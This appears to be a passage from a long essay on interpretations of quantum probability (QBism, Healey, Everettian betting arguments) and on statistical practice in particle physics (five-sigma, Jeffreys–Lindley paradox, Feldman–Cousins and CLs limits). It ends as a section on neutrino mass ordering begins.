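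Gillies noted that figures for radioactive decay, such as carbon-14's half-life of about 5,700 years, look as objective as an isotope's mass. But Brown and Ben Porath point out in *Everettian probabilities, the Deutsch-Wallace theorem and the Principal Principle* that better instruments would eventually pin down a mass, whereas even perfect instruments could mislead us about a half-life, because the theory itself allows any frequency of decays to occur by chance. A physicist who infers a 75% probability of spin up from 7,500 ups in 10,000 measurements is therefore betting that the run wasn't a fluke. So believers in objective probability need degrees of belief too, though it doesn't follow that degrees of belief are enough.

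In *Objective and Subjective Probabilities in Quantum Mechanics*, Ballentine (2007) doubts that quantum probabilities are personal beliefs. He asks what state of knowledge could lead someone to the exact formula for the probability of finding a hydrogen atom's electron at each distance from the nucleus. He can think of only a contrived example, a person who believes everything in quantum mechanics.

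### Advice for a gambler

Some physicists hold that quantum probabilities are personal beliefs. QBism, originally short for Quantum Bayesianism, applies de Finetti's view of probability to quantum mechanics. Christopher Fuchs and Rüdiger Schack developed it, working with Carlton Caves until 2006. Fuchs and Stacey (2025), in *QBism, Polishing Some Points*, recall Ballentine's remark at a 2003 conference that nobody was going to tell him the state of intergalactic hydrogen was anyone's degree of belief. They reply that it is. In QBism, an atom's quantum state is one person's catalogue of beliefs about what they would experience if they acted on the atom, and two people may assign different states to the same atom.

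The Born rule then becomes advice about how those beliefs should fit together. Suppose Anna considers measuring an atom's spin along a vertical axis and two horizontal ones at right angles to each other. Ordinary coherence lets her choose the three probabilities of "up" freely, and then choose any probability at all for a fourth, tilted axis, because these are four different experiments. Quantum mechanics is stricter. Let $x$, $y$ and $z$ be twice each probability minus one, so that certainty of up is 1 and an even chance is 0. The theory requires $x^2+y^2+z^2 \le 1$, and for an axis tilted by 60° from the vertical towards $x$ it requires

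$$P(\text{up}) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + z\cos 60^\circ + x\sin 60^\circ\right).$$

If Anna is certain of up along the vertical, then $z=1$, so $x$ and $y$ must be zero and her probability for the tilted axis must be 0.75. Ben can still insist on 50% for the tilted axis, but then he can't be more than 93.3% confident of up along the vertical. Someone whose probabilities violate the rule has to change at least one of them, but the rule doesn't determine which. Fuchs and Stacey compare this to Savage's view that ordinary probability theory can be used to find inconsistencies but doesn't determine how to resolve them.

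They can even write the rule without quantum states. Imagine a reference measurement with four possible results, $R_1$ to $R_4$, which someone could make before the tilted magnet. For a spin, the rule becomes

$$Q(\text{up}) = \sum_{i=1}^{4}\left[3P(R_i) - \tfrac{1}{2}\right]P(\text{up} \mid R_i).$$

Here $Q$ is the probability of up if nobody makes the reference measurement, and $P(\text{up} \mid R_i)$ is the probability of up after result $R_i$ if somebody does. For the laboratory's atoms, we can choose a reference measurement whose first result has probability 1/2 and whose other three results have probability 1/6 each. The probability of up is then 0.75 after the first result, and the probabilities of up after the other three add up to 1.25.

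If someone makes the reference measurement, the ordinary rule for averaging gives $\tfrac{1}{2}\times 0.75 + \tfrac{1}{6}\times 1.25 \approx 0.58$. If nobody does, the terms in brackets equal 1, 0, 0 and 0, and the answer is 0.75. If the reference result were a property the atom had all along, the measurement would reveal it and the two answers would agree. Fuchs and Stacey conclude that quantum mechanics adds a rule to probability theory without contradicting it, because 0.58 and 0.75 apply to different experiments.

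### Being certain

The atoms in the laboratory's beam all go up again at a second vertical magnet, and quantum mechanics gives this a probability of 1. Most physicists would say that something about the atom guarantees the result, but QBists disagree. Fuchs and Stacey compare the certainty to someone's complete faith that their partner will never cheat on them, which doesn't oblige the partner to be faithful. The physicist David Mermin, a convert to QBism, writes in *Making Better Sense of Quantum Mechanics* (2018) that probability 1 means "I'd bet my life on it", and that no mechanism has to enforce the result.

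Caves and colleagues give two reasons for treating even certainty as a personal belief. First, Anna is certain of up because she trusts the first magnet to work as she thinks it does, so her certainty rests on earlier beliefs about the apparatus. Second, atoms can be prepared in pairs so that measuring one makes her certain about the other, which is far away. They argue that if her certainty always reflected a property already present in the distant atom, this would conflict with locality, the principle that actions here can't instantly change things far away. If the certainty is only Anna's, her measurement changes her expectations but nothing far away.

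### How laboratories come to agree

Physicists who test a new source of atoms usually say that they are finding its unknown quantum state. For a QBist this makes no more sense than a coin's unknown chance of heads did for de Finetti, and exchangeability again provides the way out. Caves, Fuchs and Schack proved a quantum version of his theorem. If someone judges the atoms exchangeable, however many the source might produce, their state for any $n$ of them must have the form

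$$\rho^{(n)} = \int p(\rho)\;\underbrace{\rho\otimes\cdots\otimes\rho}_{n}\;d\rho.$$

Here $\rho$ is a density matrix, the general form of a quantum state. For a spin, $x$, $y$ and $z$ describe it completely. The function $p$ is a unique distribution over such states. A person who judges the atoms exchangeable therefore behaves as if all the atoms had the same unknown state and $p$ were their prior for that state. Srednicki reaches the same result more directly by treating $p$ as a probability of a probability, an idea that de Finetti rejected as meaningless.

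As with the bent coin, Anna and Ben can start from different versions of $p$ and still agree once they have seen enough atoms. Srednicki notes that we can tell before the experiment who is likely to be an exception, because their priors already concentrate on a narrow range of states.

Now suppose the laboratories have measured only along the vertical and the two horizontal axes, and the result was up every time on the vertical axis and about half the time on each horizontal axis. Anna and Ben will then agree that the probability of up is about 75% on the tilted axis, which neither of them has tried. This agreement requires the Born rule, which connects the results along one axis to beliefs about another, so de Finetti's original theorem couldn't have produced it.

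Ballentine uses an example to argue that a density matrix is a poor record of what someone knows. A photon is prepared with vertical polarisation. One observer is told only that it is vertical or horizontal, while another is told that it is vertical, horizontal or along one of two diagonals. Both assign the same density matrix. When a test then shows vertical polarisation, the first observer can infer that the photon was prepared that way, while the second gives this only a 50% probability. The example seems less damaging than Ballentine suggests, because the probabilities for one photon needn't record everything a person believes about how it was prepared. Similarly, Anna and Ben both gave the bent coin a 50% probability of heads on its first toss, yet they learned from later tosses at different speeds.

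### Why this rule, and why these frequencies?

QBists hold that the Born rule is not a matter of opinion. Caves and colleagues put it on the same footing as the laws of probability, and Fuchs and Stacey call it the objective standard by which all beliefs should relate to each other. This departs significantly from de Finetti, whose coherence requirement follows from not wanting to accept bets that lose money whatever the world is like. A gambler who is certain of up along the vertical and gives 50% to up along the tilted axis cannot be Dutch-booked. The gambler will still lose money in practice, and the reason must be how the atoms behave.

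Fuchs and Stacey agree that it has to do with the world's character, and they call why the Born rule holds "the genuine mystery". QBists hope to derive the rule from simpler principles. In *Redesigning quantum theory*, a dissertation that Fuchs supervised, Matthew Weiss starts from the probabilities that describe a reference measurement and adds restrictions until only quantum mechanics with finitely many levels remains. The derivation succeeds, but Weiss says deep questions remain about the motivation for its assumptions. He also finds that rules of the same form as the one with four reference results are common among imaginary theories that differ from quantum mechanics, so the rule's form alone can't explain why this one holds in our world.

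The philosopher Richard Healey doubts that the QBist version of the Born rule is the whole rule. In *Quantum Measurement without Ontology* (2026), he points out that the QBist version makes sense only for systems with finitely many levels, such as spins, while physicists routinely apply the Born rule to systems with infinitely many, as in quantum field theory. Fuchs and Stacey say the restriction isn't essential but makes the mathematics cleaner, and they have sometimes wondered whether it is a hint about nature.

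The frequencies are harder to explain. Fuchs and Stacey reject von Mises's collectives, Popper's propensities and Lewis's chances because they don't want any "hidden hand" behind events. In their account, nothing dictates what nature does. But then it is unclear what makes 7,500 atoms in 10,000 go up, in one laboratory after another. A subjectivist could explain the bent coin's behavior by the metal and the way people toss it, and the ice's by microstates and laws of motion. QBists have given up anything comparable, so the agreement between the rule and the atoms looks like an enormous run of luck.

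Caves and colleagues reply that an observed frequency is a fact, not a probability, and that inferring one from the other requires prior judgements about whole sequences of results. As with the coin, this explains why Anna expects the next 10,000 atoms to behave like the last, but not why they do. Someone who believes in chance can at least say that each atom had a 75% chance of going up, though this explains the pattern only if the chance is more than a name for it.

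### Could a belief be refuted?

The philosopher Philipp Berghofer is sympathetic to QBism and thinks many objections to it fail. In *Quantum Probabilities Are Objective Degrees of Epistemic Justification* (2024), he argues that QBism neither denies an external world nor implies that only one mind exists. He thinks a more serious problem is that if quantum mechanics describes only what someone believes, no result can count against it. Suppose Anna is certain that an atom will go up and it goes down. Her belief was mistaken, but on this reading the theory didn't require her to hold it.

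Fuchs and Schack now treat probabilities as part of the user's input, and the theory's output as either "consistent" or "not consistent". This seems to make the problem worse, because any single frequency is consistent with some state. If only half the atoms went up at the tilted magnet, Anna could decide that the source wasn't producing the atoms she thought it was.

Frequencies along several axes, however, can conflict with every quantum state. If every atom went up along the vertical and half went up along the tilted axis, no state would fit, since 50% on the tilted axis allows at most 93.3% on the vertical. Anyone who obeyed the Born rule and judged the atoms exchangeable would have given such a record a tiny probability in advance, whatever their prior. Under Cournot's principle, that would be a reason to give up the rule. So QBists can allow the rule to be refuted, but only by adding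 a policy about improbable events that the rule doesn't contain. Mermin's description of scientific laws as guides to betting also suggests that laws can be given up, since people abandon guides that keep losing them money.

### Between belief and frequency

Popper's propensities are one compromise. Ballentine describes a propensity as a form of causality weaker than determinism. On this view, the first magnet and the tilted one together give each atom a tendency of strength 0.75 to go up. This fits the way physicists talk, but still no instrument can measure the tendency in a single trial.

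Vervoort, who defended a frequency interpretation of the bent coin, had applied von Mises's ideas to quantum mechanics fifteen years earlier in *The interpretation of quantum mechanics and of probability* (2011). Vervoort counts the way someone observes the result as part of the experiment. A die landing on a table and a die filmed until it stops are different experiments with different probabilities. The two probabilities for the tilted magnet, 0.58 and 0.75, should therefore not be surprising, because adding a reference measurement changes the experiment. Von Mises also warned that two quantities have a joint probability only if one arrangement can measure both, and for many pairs in quantum mechanics no such arrangement exists. This makes the role of observers somewhat less mysterious, but it doesn't explain why the probability is 0.75 rather than some other number.

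Healey takes a different middle path. He holds that Born probabilities are objective but are not frequencies, propensities or any other physical thing. They are relative to what he calls an agent-situation, which is a small region of space and time, whether or not anyone is in it, together with the conditions that determine what someone there could find out.

For example, suppose a source produces pairs of atoms that always go opposite ways at magnets pointing in the same direction. Anna measures one atom along the vertical and it goes down. Relative to her situation, the other atom has a 75% probability of going up at the tilted magnet. Ben is standing beside that magnet, too far away for any signal from Anna to have arrived. Relative to his situation, the probability is 50%. On Healey's account both numbers are correct, whereas a QBist regards them as two people's beliefs, neither correct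 nor incorrect.

The account requires a change to Lewis's Principal Principle, which assumed a single time for the whole universe. Relativity has no such time, so Healey counts evidence as admissible only if it concerns events from which a signal could have reached the agent-situation. For him a probability is objective because scientists treat it as a norm. They teach the Born rule and criticise colleagues whose expectations depart from it. Engineers who build quantum computers work hard to reduce errors in preparing states, and he argues that nothing could be an error unless some state were correct.

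Healey's account describes laboratories better than QBism does. A QBist could answer that the engineers are comparing the machine's behaviour with what they all expect of it, but that is a strained way to talk about a faulty component. Still, a community can enforce a bad rule as strictly as a good one. The Born rule differs from a bad rule in that atoms keep conforming to it, and neither Healey's norms nor Anna's beliefs explain why they do.

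Berghofer's own proposal is closer to objective Bayesianism. On his view, a quantum state encodes what someone has experienced, and the Born rule gives the degree to which that experience justifies believing in each result. Anna should therefore believe to degree 0.75 that the result will be up, whether or not she actually does. He thinks this answers the objection about refutation, because the theory would be unreliable if the results kept contradicting what people ought to have expected.

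The physicist Markus Mueller once put a similar idea to Fuchs. He thought that two people's probabilities may differ because their histories differ, but that only one probability is right given everything a person has seen and remembers. Fuchs and Stacey reply that nobody has such a complete list, and that every assignment involves a leap of faith. Berghofer doesn't fully answer this objection. He too says that the person assigns the state, and he gives no rule for deriving a single state from Anna's lifetime of experience. If the laboratory has prepared the atoms with care, everyone will choose the same state. For an unfamiliar source, they would need a prior over states, which raises the difficulties of the cube factory again.

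### When every result happens

In 1957 the American physicist Hugh Everett proposed that the equation governing quantum states between measurements also holds during them. That equation is deterministic and never picks out one result. So after an atom meets the tilted magnet, the world contains one branch in which the laboratory records up and another in which it records down. *Many Retrocausal Worlds* (Ridley, 2025) describes two problems for probability in this picture. If both results are certain to happen, it is unclear what could have a probability of 75%. Even if something does, that number needs a justification, because the theory no longer includes the Born rule as a postulate.

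The physicist David Deutsch proposed an answer in 1999, and the philosopher David Wallace later made it more rigorous. They ask how a rational person who believes in the branches would bet. Brown and Ben Porath explain that in the central case, two results have equal amplitudes. Nothing in the state favours either result, so a rational bettor should value a prize on one as much as the same prize on the other.

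We can extend this to the tilted magnet, where up has a squared amplitude of 3/4 and down has 1/4. Suppose that whenever an atom goes up, a further device produces one of three results with equal amplitudes, and no bet depends on which. The up branch then splits into three, each with a squared amplitude of 1/4, the same as the down branch. The bettor should treat all four branches alike. The atom goes up in three of them, so a ticket that pays $100 for up is worth $75.

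This resembles the principle of indifference, which worked badly for the cubes. Wallace thinks the branches make this case different. When an ordinary coin lands heads, something must have broken the symmetry between heads and tails, perhaps the exact speed of the toss, and we need probabilities for whatever broke it. In Everett's picture both results occur, so nothing breaks the symmetry.

The argument assumes that the bettor cares only about prizes and amplitudes, not about how the laboratory carries out the measurement. Otherwise the extra device might change the value of the ticket. Brown and Ben Porath don't think rationality alone requires this indifference. It seems sensible to suspect, in advance, that the probability of one result depends on what else the laboratory measures. They think the best support for the assumption comes from the physics of measurement, which gives no sign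 of such a dependence. They also see it as an advantage that the theorem covers a single spin, unlike Andrew Gleason's 1957 theorem, which many people use to derive the Born rule.

Deutsch and Wallace disagree about what they have proved. Deutsch thinks probabilities come from the choices of rational people and don't exist apart from them. Wallace believes in objective chances and identifies them with the squared amplitudes, or weights, of the branches. He argues that the theorem explains why people should match their beliefs to the chances, as the Principal Principle requires, and that no one-world theory can explain this.

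Brown and Ben Porath side with Deutsch. The weights are objective, and they would be the same if nobody ever placed a bet. But on Wallace's own account, they are chances only because of the part they play in rational betting. Calling them chances for that reason assumes the Principal Principle rather than justifying it. Subjectivists can then welcome the theorem, because it would show that facts about the world and a few rules of rational choice are enough to fix a person's degrees of belief. But they would also have to accept the branches. Fuchs and Stacey refuse to do so, since in QBism the equation that produces the branches is itself a personal judgement.

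### Infinitely many atoms

Another approach uses frequencies instead of bets. After 10,000 atoms, Everett's picture contains a branch for every possible sequence of ups and downs. The branches in which the share of ups is below 74% or above 76% have a total weight of about 2%. For 100,000 atoms, their total weight is less than one part in a trillion, and it approaches zero as the number of atoms grows without limit. These weights do not by themselves show that observers will see 75%, or that the Born rule follows from the rest of the theory.

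The derivation depends on weighting branches by their squared amplitudes. If we count branches instead, nearly all of the $2^{10,000}$ sequences contain about as many ups as downs, and the typical observer sees about 50% ups. Ignoring a branch because its weight is small assumes that squared amplitudes measure how seriously to take it, which is what the derivation was supposed to establish.

Considering an infinite series of measurements doesn't help, because the frequency in an infinite series implies nothing about a finite run, as with von Mises's collectives. Nor does it help to add that the finite run is typical of the whole, because "typical" is itself a term about probability, as Deutsch (2016) points out in *The Logic of Experimental Tests, Particularly of Everettian Quantum Theory*. Using the law of large numbers to explain the coin had the same defect.

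### Testing without probability

It is also hard to see how any sequence of results could count against Everett's theory if every sequence occurs in some branch. Deutsch answers that probability has no place in fundamental physics or in how scientists test it, and that other theories have a worse problem.

Deutsch argues that if a theory has each atom going up at random with probability 0.75, nothing follows about what will happen, since every count from 0 to 10,000 remains possible. Physicists can test the theory only by adopting a rule to treat a count too far from 7,500 as a problem. The rule, which is close to Cournot's principle, concerns how scientists should behave and is not part of the theory's account of nature. Deutsch considers it arbitrary to make a theory testable by deciding to treat results it allows as problems.

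Like Popper, he regards theories as explanations, which scientists keep until they find both a flaw and a better rival. In his sense, scientists expect a result if its absence would create a problem for the explanation. He imagines two gamblers who know different theories about the atoms and bet with each other on the results. Each can use the argument from rational betting to decide which bets to accept, without using probability. If one loses heavily, only that gambler's expectations have failed, so both should agree that the loser's theory has a problem. Any experiment that physicists would ordinarily use to check the 75% is then a proper test of Everett's theory.

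In some branches, though, about half of the 10,000 atoms go up, and careful physicists there reject the Born rule. Deutsch accepts this, since he thinks no method leads everyone to the truth. The combined weight of those branches is less than one part in $10^{600}$, but that is reassuring only to someone who already has a reason to disregard small weights.

Deutsch derives the reason from the axioms of rational choice, which he concedes are also norms, so he has replaced a rule about improbable results with rules about sensible betting. This is progress if the betting rules are more compelling, and a preference for equal prizes on equal branches may well be. But a physicist who doubts that the branches exist has no use for these betting rules, and still needs some rule for deciding when the results from 10,000 atoms are too strange for 75% to be right.

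## The Higgs boson: why particle physicists report error rates

By convention, particle physicists claim a discovery only if the p-value under the accepted theory is below about 3 in 10 million. That is the probability that a measurement with normally distributed errors lands five or more standard deviations above its expected value, so they call the rule "five sigma" (σ is the symbol for standard deviation).

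On 4 July 2012, two collaborations at CERN, ATLAS and CMS, announced a new particle that they suspected was the Higgs boson. Cousins (2013), in *The Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox and Discovery Criteria in High Energy Physics*, reports that ATLAS had reached 5σ. CMS had 5σ from a similar combination of data, and 4.9σ after adding some other kinds of decay. The one-sided p-value for 5σ is $2.9 \times 10^{-7}$, which means that if there were no new particle, ordinary collisions would produce an excess at least this large, at that particular mass, about once in 3.5 million repetitions.

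Several news outlets made the common mistake of reading the p-value as the probability that the signal isn't real. The blog post *Explaining 5-sigma for the Higgs* (2012) quotes one outlet that gave a 1 in 3.5 million chance that "the signal isn't real".

### Lindley's question

Six days after the announcement, the statistician Tony O'Hagan asked a mailing list of Bayesians why physicists demanded such extreme evidence. Dennis Lindley had prompted the question, as O'Hagan (2012) recounts in *Higgs Boson*. *Selection Significance and Signification Issues in High Energy Physics* (Staley, 2013) quotes O'Hagan's argument that this demand makes sense to a Bayesian only if the particle had an extremely small prior probability or a false announcement would have dire consequences. He thought neither was the case.

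He seems right about the prior. According to *Statistics for Searches at the LHC* (2013), most particle physicists would have bet on the Higgs boson well before there was direct evidence for it. But the rule is much older than the search for the Higgs, and physicists adopted it for other reasons.

*The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics* (Grosso, Rodríguez-Benítez and Lyons, 2026) traces the 5σ threshold to a 1968 survey by the physicist Arthur Rosenfeld. At the time, physicists found new particles by looking for bumps in histograms, and Rosenfeld estimated that the field produced at least 100,000 potential bumps a year. Chance alone would produce about 135 bumps of 3σ or more each year and about three of 4σ or more, but one of 5σ only every 35 years. People were also poor at recognising real bumps. A program called GAME hid an experimenter's histogram among a hundred simulated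 ones that contained no particle. The first person to use it picked out two of the simulated histograms as significant and dismissed his own.

Physicists can now calculate this "look-elsewhere effect" for a single search. ATLAS later published a significance of 5.9σ at the mass where it found the Higgs. The probability of an equally large excess somewhere in the range of masses it searched was about 100 times greater, which reduced the significance to 5.1σ. But it isn't obvious how far "elsewhere" extends. Grosso and colleagues point out that a 3σ excess may impress the student who ran one analysis, while the spokesperson for an experiment with hundreds of analyses should expect a few. The p-value therefore depends on a choice the data don't determine, as it did when Anna and Ben had different stopping plans.

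Unknown systematic errors, such as a badly calibrated detector, are another reason for caution. Lyons (2013) notes in *Discovering the Significance of 5 sigma* that if physicists have underestimated the dominant errors by a factor of two, a 5σ result is really 2.5σ, and the p-value is about 20,000 times larger than they thought. False alarms also keep happening. *Practical Statistics for Particle Physics* (2019) describes an excess near 750 GeV, about six times the mass of the Higgs, that ATLAS saw at 3.9σ and CMS at 3.4σ, but that disappeared when the experiments took more data.

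Another reason, which Lyons calls the "subconscious Bayes' factor", is that physicists want stronger evidence for claims they find less plausible. He suggests replacing the fixed rule with a graded one that would require 3σ for the production of single top quarks (which the accepted theory predicted), 5σ for the Higgs, and more than 8σ for neutrinos that travel faster than light. Lyons thus concedes much of O'Hagan's point, because these thresholds depend partly on prior probabilities. Cousins thinks the high threshold was justified partly because a false claim would have been damaging after such a long and famous search. O'Hagan, in remarks reprinted in *Did Higgs Physicists Miss an Opportunity by Not Consulting More With Statisticians?* (2012), agreed that there were good reasons for caution but said that even the rule's users acknowledge it is "a fudge".

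### When five sigma favours no signal

O'Hagan's question suggests that 5σ is more evidence than anyone needs, but in some experiments a Bayesian can find that a 5σ result favours the hypothesis of no signal. Harold Jeffreys noticed the underlying effect in the 1930s, and Lindley showed in 1957 how extreme it could be, so it is known as the Jeffreys–Lindley paradox.

Suppose an experiment measures the strength of a possible new effect. A Bayesian gives some prior probability to the strength being exactly zero. If it isn't zero, the Bayesian's beliefs about it follow a bell curve centred on zero with standard deviation $\tau$. The measurement has a much smaller standard error, $\sigma$, and the result is $z$ standard errors from zero. The Bayes factor for no signal is then approximately

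$$\frac{\tau}{\sigma}\,e^{-z^2/2}.$$

At 5σ the exponential is about $3.7 \times 10^{-6}$. If $\tau$ is 1,000 times $\sigma$, the Bayes factor is 0.0037, which favours a signal by about 270 to 1. If $\tau$ is a million times $\sigma$, the Bayes factor is 3.7, which favours no signal, even though the p-value is the same.

Someone with a very wide prior expects any real effect to be far from zero compared with the measurement error, $\sigma$. A result only 5σ from zero is improbable if there is no effect, but under this prior it is even more improbable if there is one. Collecting more data makes $\sigma$ smaller, so a 5σ result from a larger experiment is closer to zero and is weaker evidence for a signal. The 532 heads in 1,000 tosses, which were significant at the 5% level but favoured a fair coin, were a mild example of this.

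Lyons gives a simplified example that needs no prior over signal strengths. The expected count is 1 event without a signal and 10 with one, and the experiment records 10. This is a 5.2σ excess over the no-signal expectation, and the likelihood ratio strongly favours the signal. The experiment then runs ten times as long, which raises the expected counts to 10 and 100, and it records 31 events. The excess is now 5.3σ, but the likelihood ratio favours no signal by about 120 million to 1. Cousins points out that physicists comparing two exact hypotheses like these would calculate a p-value for each, see that 31 events fit neither, and doubt both. A Bayes factor can't show that both fit badly, because it only compares them with each other.

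Many statisticians dismiss the paradox because they think hardly any effect is exactly zero, so zero should not get its own prior probability. Cousins replies that physicists often do believe in exact zeros, or in values too close to zero to measure. For example, a 1980s experiment looked for a neutral kaon decay that the accepted theory effectively forbids. Earlier work had ruled out a rate above about one in $10^8$, and the new experiment aimed for a precision of about one in $10^{12}$. Cousins gave the decay a prior probability of about 1%, with $\tau$ around $10^{-8}$. A 4σ result would then have counted against the decay, but a 5σ result would have favoured it by about 27 to 1, raising his probability that it occurs to only about 20%.

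The answer depends heavily on $\tau$, which Cousins considers personal, and also on the shape of the prior. Suppose an effect could be anywhere from one to a million times the measurement error. If a Bayesian spreads belief evenly over that range, a 5σ result slightly favours no signal, by about 1.5 to 1, but if they spread it evenly over orders of magnitude, the same result favours a signal by about 10,000 to 1. Cousins says that many experimenters think in orders of magnitude, though he doubts that this reflects a definite prior.

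Objective Bayesians have tried to remove this dependence. One proposal sets $\tau$ equal to the error of a single observation, but a result from CERN combines collisions with many sets of calibration data, so it is unclear what would count as a single observation. Bernardo, who developed reference priors, assigns no special probability to zero and gets a measure that depends almost entirely on $z$, much as a p-value does. Berger and a colleague wrote in 1987 that there is "clearly no objective Bayesian analysis" for testing an exact hypothesis. Cousins finds no consensus on what should replace p-values.

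The paradox hardly affects the Higgs, because the theory predicted how strong the signal should be at each mass. A 5σ signal of about the predicted strength has an error of about a fifth of that strength. If $\tau$ equals the predicted strength, the Bayes factor favours a signal by tens of thousands to one. Spreading the prior over 100 possible masses would still leave a Bayes factor of hundreds to one. That would be enough to convince someone who already expected the Higgs, provided they trusted the detector.

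Physicists rarely publish a p-value without a confidence interval. Readers can usually work out $\sigma$ from the interval, at least roughly, and then apply their own $\tau$. Cousins doubts that most physicists would do this calculation, but he also doubts that a Bayes factor based on an arbitrary $\tau$ would communicate the result better.

### Fewer events than expected

Frequentist methods can also give a strange answer when an experiment records fewer events than expected. Suppose a detector should record 3 background events on average, plus an unknown average number $s$ from a new particle, and it records none. The classical 95% upper limit on $s$ is the value at which a count this low would have a probability of 5%. Such counts follow the Poisson distribution, so the probability of no events is $e^{-(s+3)}$. This equals 5% when $s + 3 = 2.996$, so the upper limit is $-0.004$, which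 excludes every possible value of $s$, including zero.

The coverage is still correct because, if there is no signal, the detector will record nothing in 5% of repetitions, and a 95% method is allowed to be wrong that often. But physicists who see no events know that the method is wrong this time, so telling readers that it is usually right doesn't help. Such a case occurred in the KARMEN II neutrino experiment, which at first recorded no events when it expected 2.88 from background.

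In 1998 Gary Feldman and Cousins proposed a different way to build the interval. For each possible signal, they divide the probability of each count by the probability of that count under the non-negative signal that fits it best. They accept counts in descending order of this ratio until their total probability is at least 95%. The interval contains every signal for which the observed count is accepted. With no events and an expected background of 3, it runs from 0 to about 1.6. The interval is never empty and has at least 95% coverage.

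However, its upper limit depends oddly on the expected background. With no events and no expected background, the limit is about 3.1, and it falls as the expected background rises. If two experiments both observe no events, the one with more expected background therefore reports the tighter limit. Since no events occurred, no background events occurred either, so it is hard to see why the expected number should matter.

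The CLs method, which physicists developed at CERN's earlier collider, LEP, avoids this. It divides the probability of a count this low with the signal by the probability of one without it:

$$\mathrm{CL_s} = \frac{e^{-(s+3)}}{e^{-3}} = e^{-s}.$$

Physicists exclude a signal if this ratio is below 5%. The background cancels here, so they exclude any $s$ above 3.0. Dividing in this way stops an experiment from excluding signals it had little ability to detect. The drawback is that the method wrongly excludes a true signal less than 5% of the time, so its coverage is higher than the stated 95%. According to Grosso and colleagues, essentially all collider searches since LEP have used CLs for their limits.

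A Bayesian who starts with a uniform prior over all non-negative signals and observes no events gets a posterior density of $e^{-s}$. This puts 95% of the probability below 3.0, the same limit as CLs. The two methods agree for every possible count if physicists know the expected background exactly. CLs users can therefore publish the same limit as this Bayesian without assigning a probability to the signal.

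### What physicists believe

D'Agostini thinks physicists reason as subjective Bayesians no matter how they report their results, for example when they talk about the probable mass of the top quark. He would like them to state every result the way Laplace stated the mass of Saturn. Laplace gave odds of 10,000 to 1 that his estimate was off by less than 1%.

D'Agostini thinks many scientists consider themselves frequentists only because they express their beliefs as expected frequencies. Nobody will repeat a decade-long particle experiment, so physicists simulate the repetitions on a computer. He calls the simulation program "nothing but a collection of our best beliefs" about the reaction, the background and the apparatus.

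Lyons's graded thresholds support D'Agostini, and so does the way physicists treat quantities they need but aren't studying, such as a detector's calibration. Cousins reports that they commonly average over these quantities using priors, even when the final result is a p-value. But D'Agostini's argument about simulations goes too far. A simulation does depend on beliefs about the detector, but physicists test many of those beliefs against calibration data. And even someone who privately thinks in degrees of belief may have good reasons to publish something else, since readers of a Higgs paper don't all share its authors' priors.

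### Relative belief

Evans and Zheng (2026), in *Confidence, Statistical Evidence and Relative Belief*, propose that physicists report how the data change beliefs. They count data as evidence for a value if the data raise that value's probability, and as evidence against it if they lower it. Their measure, the relative belief ratio, is the posterior probability density of a value divided by its prior density. They call the set of values with a ratio above 1 the plausible region.

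Suppose a physicist has an exponential prior for the average signal, which favors smaller signals and puts 95% probability on fewer than 10 events. If the experiment then sees no events, the ratio of posterior to prior density at a signal $s$ is about $4.3\,e^{-s}$. The ratio is above 1 for signals below about 1.5 events, and the posterior probability that the signal is in that range is 85%. The expected background cancels, as it did in CLs.

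They object that Feldman–Cousins intervals can exclude values that fit the data better than some values they include. If a quantity can't be negative and an instrument with a standard error of 1 reads 1.70, the 95% interval runs from 0.06 to 3.66. It includes 3.6 and excludes 0.05, although the reading would be more probable if the true value were 0.05 than if it were 3.6. This is a reasonable objection to treating the interval as a summary of the evidence, but Feldman and Cousins designed it to have a known error rate.

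The plausible region depends on the prior when there are few data. For the first KARMEN II result, Evans and Zheng tried 20 priors and got upper limits from 0.73 to 2.74. After they added a second result of 11 events, with 12.3 expected from background, the limits were all between about 0.5 and 0.7.

They keep frequentist calculations for planning. Before an experiment, they calculate how often the plausible region would miss the true value or include values that are wrong by an amount that matters. They use these error rates to decide how much data to collect, not as the result of the experiment. In one example, a single measurement guarantees only 70% coverage, while ten guarantee 90%.

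Relative belief describes the Jeffreys–Lindley paradox more fully but doesn't remove it. If $\tau$ is a million times $\sigma$, a 5σ result gives zero a ratio of about 3.7, which counts as evidence for no signal. Evans and Zheng also measure the strength of evidence by the posterior probability of all values whose ratios are no higher than that of the value in question. Here that probability is below one in a million, so the evidence for zero is extremely weak, and a physicist would still have to decide whether to announce a discovery.

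### A reporting standard

Reporting 5σ doesn't commit anyone to a frequentist meaning of probability. The 1 in 3.5 million is the probability of an excess at least that large if there is no new particle, and it comes out the same under three interpretations of probability. A frequentist can understand it as a frequency in imagined repetitions, and a believer in chance can say that it follows from the quantum chances in each collision. For D'Agostini, it is how strongly someone who accepted the background model should have expected such an excess.

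Many physicists use both frequentist and Bayesian methods without settling what probability means. In *Accelerating Discovery*, a thesis on data from the Belle II experiment, Gärtner (2025) reports Bayesian intervals and Bayes factors along with a significance of 3.0σ. Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026), in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, present frequentist and Bayesian accounts of uncertainty side by side and decline to advocate either. Staley (2017), in *Pragmatic warrant for frequentist statistical practice*, defends particle physicists' mainly frequentist methods on practical grounds that don't require a theory of what probability is.

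There is a strong practical case for reporting error rates, because members of a large collaboration can agree more easily on how often background would imitate a signal than on how probable the signal was beforehand. A subjective Bayesian can accept the five-sigma rule for the same reason, since nearly everyone expects it to produce few false announcements. But the rule doesn't determine how confident anyone should be that a particular discovery is real. Physicists still need a prior to judge that, and Lyons's requirement of more than 8σ for faster-than-light neutrinos suggests that they already use one.

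## The ordering of the neutrino masses: one question under three kinds of analysis

Physicists have the same trouble weighing priors against data in a question that is still open. Neutrinos are very light particles without electric charge, and they have three possible masses. Experiments have measured the differences between the squares of these masses, but have not shown whether two are light and one is heavier, or one is light and two are heavier. Most of the odds physicists have reported since 2016 favour the first arrangement, but they range from less than 2 to 1 to about 10,000 to 1.

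A neutrino starts out as one of three types, such as an electron neutrino, and each type is a mixture of states with masses $m_1$, $m_2$ and $m_3$. The mixture changes as the neutrino travels, so a distant detector finds fewer electron neutrinos than the source produced. The rate of this oscillation depends on the masses only through the differences between their squares. With masses in electronvolts (an electron's is about 511,000 eV), $m_2^2$ exceeds $m_1^2$ by about 0.000075, and $m_3^2$ differs from both by about 0.0025. In the normal ordering $m_3$ is the heaviest mass, and in the inverted ordering it is the lightest.

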